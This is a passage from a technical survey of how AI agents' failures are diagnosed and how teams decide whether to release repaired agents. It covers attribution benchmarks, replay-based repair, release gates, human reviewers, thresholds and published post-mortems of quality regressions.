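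Researchers disagree in the same way. *AgentRx* (2026) looks for the earliest failure from which the agent doesn't recover, which here is step 3. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) looks for the action after which the goal can no longer be reached, which is step 5. Two methods could therefore name different steps and each be right under its own definition.

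Chance also makes the cause harder to identify. If the agent rarely misreads prices, restarting it from step 1 without correcting anything would usually produce the refund, and someone applying the definition carelessly would blame step 1. A proper test also replays the original step to measure how often the agent succeeds without any correction.

### How the methods work

The simplest methods have a language model read the transcript. Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025, introduced three versions. In the first, the model reads the whole transcript at once and names the step where the mistake happened. In the second, it reads one step at a time, along with all earlier steps, and decides whether the mistake has happened yet. In the third, it decides which half of the transcript contains the mistake, discards the other half, and repeats.

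Halving a 64-step transcript until one step remains takes six decisions, and all of them have to be right. If each is right 90% of the time, all six are right 53% of the time.

A second group of methods checks the transcript against rules that should always hold. *AgentRx* has a language model write rules for a correct trial and checks every step against them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* explains that a judge then receives the list of violations, so it doesn't have to work from the raw transcript. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, present AgentScope, which arranges the steps in a graph and looks for ten kinds of failure, such as an action that contradicts the plan before it. A language model carries out these checks too, so the verdicts can vary even though the rules are fixed. AgentScope then selects the violation that best explains the bad outcome.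 It took about 25 seconds on a four-step transcript and over 12 minutes and 242 model calls on a 120-step one.

In the refund example, a rule requiring every quoted sum to follow from the prices the tools returned would catch the mistake at step 3 or 4.

Replay methods test a suspected cause by changing it. *DoVer* (2025) forms a hypothesis about the faulty step, writes an edit that should fix it, keeps everything before that step, and reruns the system from there. *CausalFlow* (2026) also changes single steps and looks for the smallest repair that works. *AgenTracer* uses replay and planted faults to label failures automatically, then trains a small model on the labeled failures to diagnose new ones from their transcripts.

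Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that claims about causes need evidence from replay, because a finished transcript doesn't show whether an event caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. They are right about the logic, but replay has its own source of error. They restored exact copies of 24 saved states and compared what happened next with the original run. Of the 24 restored runs, 9 diverged from the original when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and 20 diverged when the failure rate was 20%.

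The saved states omitted the position in the random number sequence. All the restored copies agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. Saving the position made all 24 match the original. The divergence never changed the final grade, but a fixed program was making the decisions, and a language model might react differently. For a refund agent, the test harness would have to restore the simulated customer and the tools' behavior as well as the shop's database.

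### Accuracy on the benchmarks

Who&When contains 184 failed trials by multi-agent systems, with the decisive mistake in each labeled by people. Naagarajan and Streif give the original accuracy at finding the exact step of the mistake as 25.5% on the shorter trials and 8.8% on the longer ones. TRAIL, another benchmark from 2025, contains agent transcripts with labeled errors, and *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) summarizes TRAIL's result as a significant failure of language models at automated debugging.

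Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply prompted five of them. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on the short trials and Claude Opus 4.8 on the long ones.

| Benchmark | Failed trials | Origin of the failures | Exact steps found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short trials | 126 | Natural | 25.5% in 2025, 43% to 52% with newer models |
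| Who&When, long trials | 58 | Natural | 8.8% in 2025, 25% to 39% with newer models |
| AgentErrata | 303 | Planted | 28% to 35% with AgentScope |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | Natural | 24% with the best method |

The percentages for the newer models correspond to 63 short trials and 28 long ones, about half the benchmark. The best result on the long trials is therefore 11 out of 28, and the true rate could be from 24% to 58%.

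On Who&When, AgentScope found the exact step that caused the failure in 25% to 38% of short trials and 22% to 26% of long ones. These results suggest that a better model can help as much as a more elaborate method, but they don't show that AgentScope's rules are useless, because it used older models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. *AgenTracer*'s small model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18%, but much stronger models have since replaced both, so a better model might help as much there too.

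Bi and colleagues also report 78% for AgentScope on the short trials, but this counts any answer within three steps of the labeled step as correct. The short trials average nine steps, so that seven-step window covers most of the transcript. GPT-5.1 reached 79% on the same measure just by reading the transcript once.

AgentScope's advantage is clearest on AgentErrata, where plain reading found only 1% to 18% of the exact steps. But Bi and colleagues built this benchmark themselves by planting the ten kinds of failure that AgentScope checks for, so it favors AgentScope. An agent in use may fail in other ways.

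*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what a release team faces. It collects natural failures from five sets of tasks, including programming, travel planning and web browsing. The transcripts average 156 steps, and half the trials continued for 48 steps or more after the labeled cause. In one trial, an agent mistook a nightly hotel price for the price of two nights. Later checks corrected a different error in the budget but left the hotel price wrong.

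With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plain reading of the whole transcript found 7.6% of the causes, halving found 3.4%, and the researchers' method found 24.1%. Their method summarizes the transcript in segments, retrieves the original text of suspicious steps, and checks whether each error was already present in an earlier instruction. On a subset of 200 trials, it found 30% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3, while plain reading by GPT-5.6 Sol found 17%.

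#### Scores that need no diagnosis

A method can score well on some benchmarks without examining the failures. Naagarajan and Streif found that on three sets of τ-bench failures, always naming the last step as the cause was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. None of the methods they tested on those sets did as well.

The rule works because of how the researchers labeled the failures. Only 66 of 596 failures contained an action that made the goal impossible to reach. In the rest, the agent stopped while it could still have succeeded, and the researchers by convention labeled the point where it stopped. When they told one judge about this convention, its accuracy on one set rose from 41% to 85%, because most of its apparent errors had come from using a different definition.

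Some attribution scores are still informative. On the short Who&When trials, always naming the first step is right only 16% of the time, well below the newer models' results. A benchmark should report the best score that a fixed rule like this can achieve, so that readers can see how much better a method does.

Planted failures create a different shortcut, because the inserted text can stand out. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 of these failures, each made by replaying the start of a successful trial and then inserting an error. This method gives a definite label with little effort. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step without seeing the others. It found 95% to 100% of the planted errors in the two agent systems that recorded their reasoning. GPT-4.1, given the whole transcript, found 59% in one of these systems.

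A classifier that never compares two steps can't detect that a quoted price contradicts an earlier tool reply, so it must have relied on something about the wording. In one of the systems, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped right after the planted error. Models trained on those labels scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning to the later steps.

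On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes planted and natural failures, a word-based classifier found 66% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the natural ones. There were only 55 natural failures, and they came from different kinds of task, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, a team that chose a diagnostic tool by its score on planted errors could easily choose the wrong one.

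### Do people agree on the cause?

Benchmark labels for natural failures depend on human judgment, and people often disagree. Twenty-two graduate students in computer science labeled LongRCA Bench. Of 310 pairs of independent labels, 40.3% matched on the exact step and 38.1% were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts then reviewed the disagreements. The final quality check removed 60 of 1,200 trials because the cause remained ambiguous or the label was invalid or poorly supported.

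Comparing a model's 30% with a perfect score would therefore be unfair. If each annotator finds the right step with probability $q$, and two annotators rarely choose the same wrong step, they agree with probability about $q^2$. Agreement of 40.3% then implies that $q$ is about 63%. By this rough estimate, the best automatic results are about half as accurate as a single trained person.

The estimate assumes that each failure has one right answer. Kim and colleagues (2026) reject that assumption in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. They asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to the failure in 289 transcripts, and the experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect the agent to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. TRAIL also gives reason to doubt that assumption, since 81% of its 143 transcripts contain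 more than one labeled error.

In and colleagues conclude that most of the low scores come from benchmarks that accept only one answer, rather than from weak models. When they sampled several answers from a model, the answers covered steps that different experts had marked. The criticism is fair, but sampling more answers also raises the chance that one of them matches. A developer who receives five suspected causes still has to find out which to fix.

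### Repairing the diagnosed step

Replay can settle some of these disputes by testing whether a diagnosis works, even if it doesn't match a label. Canale and Soulis did this in *ReplayRCA* (2026), using a simulated back office for an online shop where agents issued refunds, canceled orders, corrected stock records and sent emails. They gave 13 models the transcripts of 62 failed trials, which averaged 66 steps, and told them that each trial had failed. For each trial, the model had to name one step and one replacement action.

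The test harness restored the state just before that step, carried out the replacement, and let the original agent continue. It did this five times, then did the same with the agent's original action:

$$\text{repair effect} = \text{success rate after the new action} - \text{success rate after the original action}$$

The second term removes successes the agent would have achieved anyway. The harness also deleted free-text explanations from the new action, so the diagnosing model couldn't use them to give the agent advice.

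The repair effect ranged from 32 to 51 percentage points across the 13 models. It was largest for Grok 4.7, with the agent succeeding 55.8% of the time after the model's corrections and about 4.5% of the time when it repeated the original action at the same step. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. There were five failures that no model could repair.

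In one trial, the agent failed because its email to the customer about compensation was missing or incomplete. Nine models replaced the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five continuations. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the refund amount at step 42. All five continuations then failed, whereas three of five had succeeded with the original refund. A benchmark that accepts answers within one step of the label would have counted this harmful diagnosis as correct.

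The same model can also choose a different step when it diagnoses a failure again. GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same 62 failures twice and chose the same step both times in 74% of them. A different choice isn't necessarily wrong, because corrections at steps other than the one most of the other models chose still had an average effect of 31 points, compared with 48 points for corrections at that step.

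#### Compared with trying again

Part of a repair's apparent success comes from retrying. When Canale and Soulis restarted the agent at a random step with its original action, it succeeded 27.7% of the time. With a diagnosed correction it succeeded 55.8% of the time, so a team choosing between the two would gain 28 points from the correction, not 51. The 51-point gain shows that the correction mattered at the diagnosed step, where repeating the original action usually repeated the mistake.

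The experiment also left out failures that are easy to fix by retrying. It began with 124 clean failures and kept the 78 in which the agent failed at least two of three attempts. In most of the other 46, the agent presumably passed both retries. A further check removed trials in which the agent often recovered without help, leaving the 62. The results therefore apply to persistent failures by fairly small models.

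Stronger agents may have few such failures. Qwen 3.8 Flash passed 92% of one group of tasks on the first attempt. Only three of its failures in 210 attempts were repeated, and those trials succeeded 60% to 80% of the time when restarted without any correction. Retrying would be the easier fix for this agent in a test environment, but a refund agent in the live shop gets only one attempt.

Retries don't always work well. Canale and Soulis cite an earlier set of failures, from a study called SymTrace, in which unguided reruns repaired only 6.9%. The benefit of a diagnosis therefore has to be compared with that of retries on the same failures. *CausalFlow* turned a substantial share of failed trials into successes on four benchmarks, and AgentDebug, another diagnostic tool, feeds corrections back to the agent and reruns it. According to Canale and Soulis, neither paper compared its repairs with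 a replay of the original action at the same step, so some of the successes may have come from the retry itself.

#### From one trial to the next release

Correcting one action fixes one trial, but a release team needs a change to the agent that helps in new trials. Better evidence for such a change comes from two cases where researchers turned a diagnosis into a general instruction and ran the agent again. The connection hint helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the instruction to inspect the database first helped Granite 4 Small.

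End-to-end results alone can't show why an agent failed. A transcript can, but reading one is error-prone, and on long transcripts the best automatic methods miss the step labeled as the cause more than two times in three. These methods are more useful on a group of failures than on a single one. Suppose 20 failed refunds have the same cause, and a model identifies it 30% of the time and otherwise names scattered steps. About six diagnoses will agree, which is enough to show a developer where to look first. This won't work if the model makes the same mistake every time, for instance by always blaming the last step.

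The developer should then run both the old and the repaired versions on the failed tasks, because an inconsistent agent will pass many of them on a second attempt even if the repair is useless.

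## How teams decide on releases in practice

Few companies publish how they decide whether to release a repaired agent to customers. The evidence comes from surveys, interviews and a handful of developers' accounts of their own release gates. In most of these, people's judgment plays a large part in the decision.

### What teams report

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026). Their main survey figures cover the 86 respondents whose agents were in production or a pilot. Every question was optional, so some figures rest on far fewer answers.

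| Finding | Share | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| The team has no benchmark set | 75% | 15 of 20 interviewed teams |
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 23 of 31 survey answers |
| LLM judges check it | 52% | 16 of 31 |
| Fixed rules check it | 42% | 13 of 31 |
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 41 of 60 |

The 15 teams without a benchmark set (a curated set of tasks with expected outputs) relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one.

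The interviewed teams described practical obstacles to testing their agents. Regulated fields have little public data, and teams working on insurance claims and computer outages spent months collecting and labeling their own. A company that automates communication for clients found a standard test set unworkable because each client had its own tools and local dialogue. Some results also arrive too late to guide a release. An insurance team may learn that its agent was wrong only from a financial loss or a patient's delayed approval. Programming teams could check results more easily because they could compile the code and run its tests.

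The 74% figure for human evaluation includes both judging test answers before a release and approving the agent's actions in live use. An engineer's approval of every change to a server therefore counts, even though the engineer may never have tested the agent as a whole.

Even if the sample were random, the true share could be between 57% and 86%, because there were only 31 answers. The sample wasn't random, since Pan and colleagues recruited through their own networks and at events for agent builders. They advise against reading the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

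LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* is larger and slightly newer, with 1,340 responses from November and December 2025. LangChain sells software for monitoring and testing agents, so its respondents may be unusually interested in both. Even so, only 52.4% of their organizations ran tests on a prepared set, and 37.3% evaluated live use. Among those with agents in production, 22.8% did no evaluation. Organizations that evaluated their agents used human review (59.8%) slightly more often than LLM judges (53.3%).

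Neither survey shows how often a bad score stops a release, and interviews suggest that many teams have never agreed on whether it should. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, though not all of the products were agents. Seventeen had trouble turning their evaluation results into improvements. One interviewee asked colleagues whether they would withdraw a product that scored badly on groundedness (whether the source documents support its answers), and nobody replied. The team had chosen groundedness because colleagues objected to it less than to the alternatives.

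Another interviewee described teams that learned of a problem late in development and released the product anyway. These teams had measurements but no release gate. This interviewee preferred to start with a list of outcomes that must never happen, turn each into a requirement, and tie every test to one of them. A failed test then shows which requirement the product doesn't meet, and the team has already agreed that the requirement matters.

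### A gate followed over 38 runs

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of a release gate in use. The system tested was a marketing assistant made up of eight cooperating agents. The test harness ran the whole suite each time developers merged a change into the main version. This produced 38 runs over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases.

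| Measure | Threshold | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | At least 80% | 91.5% to 100% |
| Context kept over several turns | At least 90% | Always 100% |
| Response time, 95th percentile | Under 15 seconds | 8.0 to 14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96% to 100% |
| Evidence coverage | At least 80% | 50% to 100% |

Evidence coverage is the share of answers that cite outside evidence, among those that need it. The gate promotes a build that meets all five thresholds. It triggers a rollback if any percentage is below 70% of its threshold, which for evidence coverage means below 56%. Builds between those limits stay on hold until an engineer reviews them.

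In the first two runs, the assistant passed all 59 tasks and responded quickly enough, but only half of the answers that needed to cite evidence did so. The gate rejected both builds and promoted the other 36. It would have promoted all 38 if it had checked only task success and response time.

The study gives a good example of a fault that a success rate can miss, but it's weak evidence that the gate works. The only severe failures were the two builds that fell below the rollback limit for evidence coverage, so removing that measure was bound to let them through. The other four measures met their thresholds in every run, so a gate with evidence coverage alone would have produced the same 38 decisions.

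Nobody outside the company used the system, so the team could not use customer complaints to check whether the two rejected builds were bad and the 36 others were good. The evidence score may also have come from very few tests. Scores of 50%, 86% and 90% are possible with as few as two, seven and ten evidence tests. If the first suite had only two, a single missing citation was enough to cause a rollback.

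Maiorano's study also compared the gate with human judgment. Two people and an LLM judge read 40 answers that the gate had passed and 20 that it had failed, without knowing the gate's results. The published agreement figures imply that one person accepted 90% of the passed answers and 90% of the failed ones. The other accepted 85% of the passed answers and 70% of the failed ones.

Some of this mismatch is reasonable, because 16 of the 20 failures were for slow responses, which readers of the text couldn't see. The passed answers are more worrying, because the two people rejected 10% and 15% of them and the LLM judge rejected 22.5%, for faults such as invented product features and replies that broke off. If the sample is typical, the average task success of 97.9% would be 85% to 90% by the people's standards and about 77% by the judge's, which is below the gate's threshold.

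Breaking an agent on purpose gives a fairer test of a gate, because the team knows in advance which versions are bad. Maiorano did this with a support ticket system in a companion paper, *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026). The gate blocked a version that lacked key safety rules, whose policy score fell by 97 percentage points on customer service tickets and 93 on IT tickets. It also blocked a version with a subtler change to ticket routing, which lowered the score by eight and two points respectively.

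With 60 tickets in each set, a two-point drop is about one ticket. A gate that blocks a release over one ticket would probably block many harmless versions. Running an unchanged version through the gate repeatedly would show how often this happens.

In *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (2026), the developers of a production agent deliberately broke one layer of its scaffold at a time to compare overall and partial scores. The overall pass rate fell by only 3 to 8 points, while the pass rate on the broken layer's own tests fell by 25 to 91. These tests don't call a language model, so the whole suite takes about 2.4 seconds and can run on every change. They can't detect faults in the model's decisions, but they save the team from searching a long transcript for a bug in ordinary code.

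### Deciding by flips

*AgentDevel* bases its release gate on which tasks change between passing and failing, instead of on the average success rate. An automated developer, based on Claude Code, studies the current version's failures and proposes one new version at a time. The gate accepts the new version if it fixes enough tasks of the kind it was meant to fix and breaks few that used to pass. Success rates roughly doubled on three of four benchmarks, for example from 15% to 30% on SWE-bench Verified.

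On StableToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks, the gate accepted eight of 11 candidates. Looking at which tasks flipped between passing and failing, rather than comparing totals, changed one of the 11 decisions. The gate rejected the third candidate, which had the most fixes (42) but also 28 regressions. A comparison of totals would have accepted it because it passed 14 more tasks than the previous version. The other two rejected candidates broke more tasks than they fixed, so a comparison of totals would have rejected them too.

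That one decision would matter a great deal if all 28 regressions were refunds to the wrong customer, but they may have been chance. They came from about 700 tasks that had previously passed, and even the most consistent agent that Rabanser and colleagues tested would fail about 28 of 700 previously passed tasks when the same version was run again. The accepted candidates had only two to five regressions each, which is surprisingly few for a comparison based on single runs. StableToolBench is designed to give repeatable results, which may partly explain the low numbers.

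The paper also ran the process on WebArena with and without the flip gate:

| | With the gate | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Total fixes | 214 | 230 |
| Total regressions | 18 | 95 |
| Releases with too many regressions | 0 | 4 |
| Success on the development tasks | 78.5% | 81.0% |
| Success on held-out tasks | 34.2% | 35.0% |

The gate clearly reduced regressions on the development tasks, but this was almost certain to happen because it uses those tasks to reject candidates. It brought no improvement on the held-out tasks, which nobody used during development. The result there was 0.8 points worse with the gate, a difference too small to matter, since the paper's two figures for the full process, 34.2% and 35.5%, are 1.3 points apart.

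The counts don't fit the scores either. Both processes started from the same version, so the one with the gate, which had a net gain of 196 tasks, should have scored higher on the development tasks than the one without it, which had a net gain of 135. The paper reports that it scored lower. There is still good reason to watch flips, but these numbers add little support for doing so.

The most useful figures in the table are the two success rates with the gate, 78.5% and 34.2%. If a team keeps repairing an agent until it passes a particular set of tasks, the results on those tasks will be much less informative about how the agent will do on others. A release decision should therefore be based partly on tasks the developers haven't worked on.

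### Separate minimums or one score

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each agent that a bank uses. Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. The record covers how independently the agent acts, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. The bank then tests whether the record is accurate.

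Under the proposal, testers set minimum results, called floors, before they run anything, and report each measure separately rather than combining them into a composite score. If the agent fails a safety floor, the bank can't issue the record, however well the agent does on average. In Maiorano's first run, the four percentages were 100%, 100%, 97% and 50%. They average 87%, so a composite threshold of 80% would have let the build through despite the 50% result.

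The company account with the most detail does use a composite. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe customer service at Keeta, the food delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan. Keeta wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with a smaller model of its own, which would cut the cost of serving an order by 70.5%. A candidate has to pass three stages:

1. It handles simulated customers, and a separate inspection looks for bad cases in the resulting transcripts. Its combined score must at least equal that of the version in use.
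2. It serves real customers in a comparison with GPT-5.4.
3. A person approves the release.

After five rounds of improvement, Keeta's model had a combined score of 96.07, against 96.10 for GPT-5.4. The published figures fit a plain average of simulation accuracy and the share of transcripts without a bad case. On that reading, the two models reached almost the same total in different ways:

| | Simulation accuracy | Transcripts without a bad case | Combined score |
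|---|---|---|---|
| Keeta's model | 94.1% | 98.0% | 96.07 |
| GPT-5.4 | About 96.8% | 95.4% | 96.10 |

Keeta's model completed fewer of the simulated cases but made fewer serious mistakes. That may well be a good tradeoff for a food delivery service, but the combined score doesn't show that a tradeoff was made. The same formula would also accept a later version that gained two points of accuracy by adding two points of bad cases. Setting a separate minimum standard for each measure would prevent that.

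The second stage offers some protection. User satisfaction with the first version of Keeta's model was 4.6 points lower than with GPT-5.4, but satisfaction with the last two versions was 0.3 and 1.7 points higher. These results from real customers supported the conclusion that the models had become comparable.

Which measure should have a minimum score depends on who will use the agent. *Read and Ignore* (2026) tested ten models on office work in public services and ranked them by how much they produced. In one selection, one of the least productive models was chosen because none of its files contradicted the official records or consisted of boilerplate. An office that has to correct every wrong budget figure by hand has good reason to prefer that model.

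### What a human reviewer changes

A person who approves each refund can make a weak agent safe enough to release, if they actually check each one. Hsu and colleagues want banks to prove that reviewers do this checking. If the approval log shows that reviewers accept nearly everything immediately, their proposal would class the agent as more independent than its settings indicate, and the agent would have to meet the requirements for that level.

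The evidence includes how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. Testers can also plant harmless but clearly wrong proposals, count how many the reviewers catch, and block any they miss before they take effect. This needs a fair number of planted errors. A reviewer who catches 16 out of 20 has a measured catch rate of 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

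The share of errors that reviewers catch can also change with the agent. Hsu and colleagues cite long-standing research in which people who monitor a competent automatic system become slower and less attentive. Suppose the shop's old agent gets 10% of refunds wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of those errors, so 2% go out wrong. The new agent gets only 5% wrong, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches only half of the errors, so 2.5% go out wrong. An end-to-end test of the agent alone would show a clear improvement, so a team that relies on reviewers should test the agent and the reviewers together.

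People are also inconsistent when they judge test results. Maiorano's two evaluators agreed on 83% of answers, but they accepted most answers, so they would often have agreed by chance. Their kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.36. Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed use an LLM judge that scores its confidence in each response. Experts review the low-confidence responses, and also a random sample of the high-confidence ones to check whether the judge's confidence is justified.

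### Choosing a threshold

Official guidance doesn't specify what success rate an agent needs before release. Hsu and colleagues reviewed the main frameworks and found no metric or threshold in the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't define levels of autonomy. In April 2026, US bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on model risk. NIST's initiative on agent standards prioritizes security evaluations, agent identity and interoperability rather than task success rates.

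Teams therefore choose their own thresholds, often by looking at past results. Maiorano's system had a task success rate of 92% to 95% before the study, so the 80% threshold left a margin of 12 to 15 points. This margin kept small fluctuations from blocking releases, but it also made the threshold almost irrelevant, because a build could have failed 20% of tasks and still been released. Past averages describe the agent's normal performance but don't measure how much failure customers can tolerate.

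Keeta avoids this slack by requiring a candidate to match the version in use, but measurement error weakens this rule. A slightly worse candidate will match or beat the current version's measured score nearly half the time, so small losses can add up over several releases. Also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version would reveal the decline, and Keeta's live comparison with GPT-5.4 does something similar.

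A team could also base the threshold on evidence about users. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, proposes learning from past launches. The team collects earlier changes that have both an offline test result and an A/B test, and estimates how well a change in the offline score predicts the change for users. It uses this estimate to set a gate for deciding whether to release a new version, reject it, or send it to an A/B test.

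Schultzberg's running example is a support agent with 200 past launches. Offline improvements explain 60% of the variation in the true effects on users, which is a fairly strong relationship. Noise in the measurements would make it look like 24%, so the method corrects for that first. If the team accepts a 5% risk of a wrong decision, the paper's formulas imply these rules:

- Release without an A/B test if the offline score rises by at least 3.8 points.
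- Reject without an A/B test if it falls by at least 3.9 points.
- Run an A/B test in all other cases, which would be about 90% of changes.

The result was even more cautious on real data. Schultzberg applied the method to 183 past experiments from the media site Upworthy, where the offline score only weakly predicted users' reactions, and the gate sent all 183 to an A/B test. These experiments didn't involve agents, and checking a database for a refund is probably a better predictor than scoring web content, but few teams have measured how good their predictor is.

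A gate that works well at first can also stop working without anyone noticing, because the team no longer sees how changes affect users when it releases them without an A/B test. Schultzberg recommends still running A/B tests on a random share of the changes that the gate would release.

Many teams don't have 200 launches to learn from, and a shop may not want to test a doubtful refund agent on half of its customers. These teams can start with a small group of customers. One system described in the survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) combines an offline gate with a gradual rollout and lets the agent pass difficult cases to a person. The team measures a new baseline for a different model before switching to it.

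### When the test set grows

A threshold keeps its meaning only as long as the tests stay the same. Maiorano's team added tests whenever it discovered a new kind of failure, and over the four weeks the success rate fell significantly (p = 0.004). Maiorano attributes the decline to harder tests but notes that the study can't prove it. Grouping the runs by the size of the main suite supports that explanation:

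| Tests in the suite | Runs | First run | Last run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 9 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 86 | 9 | 94.2% | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| 88 | 4 | 95.5% | 100% | 97.2% |
| 106 | 8 | 93.4% | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| 133 | 2 | 95.5% | 98.5% | 97.0% |

The success rate dropped each time the suite grew, and had risen again by the last run with that suite. The agent was probably improving even though its success rate fell overall. Some of the recovery may only mean that the developers had fixed the agent's failures on tests they knew about, as *AgentDevel* suggests with its gap between development and held-out tasks.

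The total doesn't show what happened at any of these steps. The agent passed all 88 tests in one run, then failed seven of 106 in the next. If all seven failures were among the 18 added tests, the agent may have been no worse than before, but if any were among the original 88, the new build had regressions. The team can find out by reporting the old and new tests separately and running the previous build on the 18 added tests.

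Other measures shift with the suite too. Across builds, the safety score changed only when the set of tests changed. It was 97% in every run with 59 or 86 tests, 98% with 88, and 96% with 106. Response times rose as the team added complicated tasks, reaching 14.6 seconds against a limit of 15. A few more slow tasks could have blocked a release even though the assistant was no slower than before.

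Release decisions are harder for Keeta because its business rules change, so an answer that was right last month may be wrong today. It builds a new simulation test from the latest rules and freezes it before running any candidate. Keeta must also run the version in use on the new test, because a score from an older test would not be comparable with the candidate's.

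## Releases that passed their tests and failed in use

A version that passes its release gate can still serve customers worse than the one it replaced. Developers sometimes publish post-mortems of such releases that explain what they tested, what went wrong and how they found out. Anthropic and OpenAI have published several detailed ones.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes caused the decline that users of its programming agent noticed in spring 2026:

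| Change | In use | Test results before release |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the default reasoning effort from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly worse output, much shorter waits |
| Delete old reasoning when a user returns to a session after more than an hour | March 26 to April 10 | No fault found |
| Add a line to the prompt that limits the length of messages | April 16 to April 20 | No regression found |

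Tests of the lower reasoning effort correctly showed a slight drop in quality. Anthropic expected users to accept this in return for shorter waits, but users told the company they preferred the better output. Most had nevertheless kept the new default, so Anthropic could have concluded from usage figures alone that they were content.

A bug in the second change deleted the old reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session instead of once, so the agent lost the record of why it had made its earlier edits and began repeating itself. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's staff.

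The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and test trials normally run without a break. In the shop example, this would be a customer who hears both sums, goes to lunch and comes back to say yes. A test harness could simulate the break by moving a clock forward, but the test's designers would have to think of including it. Anthropic's staff were also unlikely to notice the bug, because an unrelated change to the display of reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

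The third change added a line to the prompt instructing the agent to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of testing found no regression. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure their effects and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the line.

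A drop that small is hard to detect. If it means three percentage points from a success rate of 80%, a paired comparison would need about 1,400 tasks to detect it reliably, using Wang's estimate of the variance. The drop could also be partly chance, because a team that runs many evaluations will see some scores fall. It is more credible because it appeared in both models, and withdrawing one line of a prompt takes so little effort that weak evidence is enough to justify it.

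Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but couldn't at first distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, which made the decline look broad and inconsistent. User reports, some with examples engineers could reproduce, eventually led Anthropic to the causes. Fortune (2026) reported that by then several users had canceled their subscriptions and an AI executive at AMD had publicly called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

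Anthropic now requires every prompt change to go through a broad set of evaluations for each model. Changes that could reduce quality also get a longer trial period and a gradual rollout, and more employees will use the exact version customers have.

Anthropic also tried automated code review on the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 didn't find it. But Anthropic already knew the change was faulty, so the experiment doesn't show how many false alarms such a review would raise.

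### Faults in the servers

Some failures begin outside the agent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs in the systems that ran its models in August and September 2025:

- **Routing.** From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs.
- **Corrupted output.** From August 25, a configuration error occasionally made the model insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or write obvious syntax errors in code.
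- **Lost words.** A change to the way the model selects its next word exposed a compiler bug, which sometimes removed the most probable choice.

Anthropic normally checked such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, then gave them to a small group of users before wider release. These checks missed the bugs. The company says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An end-to-end test gives full credit to an agent that makes a mistake and recovers, so it can miss this kind of damage.

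The routing error was also too small at first for any ordinary test to detect. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until a routine change on August 29 redistributed work among the servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%.

Suppose the same share of the shop's conversations had gone to the wrong servers and all of those conversations had failed. If 0.8% were misrouted, a success rate of 80% would have dropped to 79.4%, and a team would need about 62,000 trials per version to detect the difference reliably. If 16% were misrouted, about 180 trials per version would have been enough, but only if they ran on the live servers at the time. Few teams would run an agent's release tests for a routine change in server load.

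A fault in a small share of requests can affect many people, because each person sends many requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Conversations that reached the wrong server tended to stay there, so some users had a much worse experience than the average suggests.

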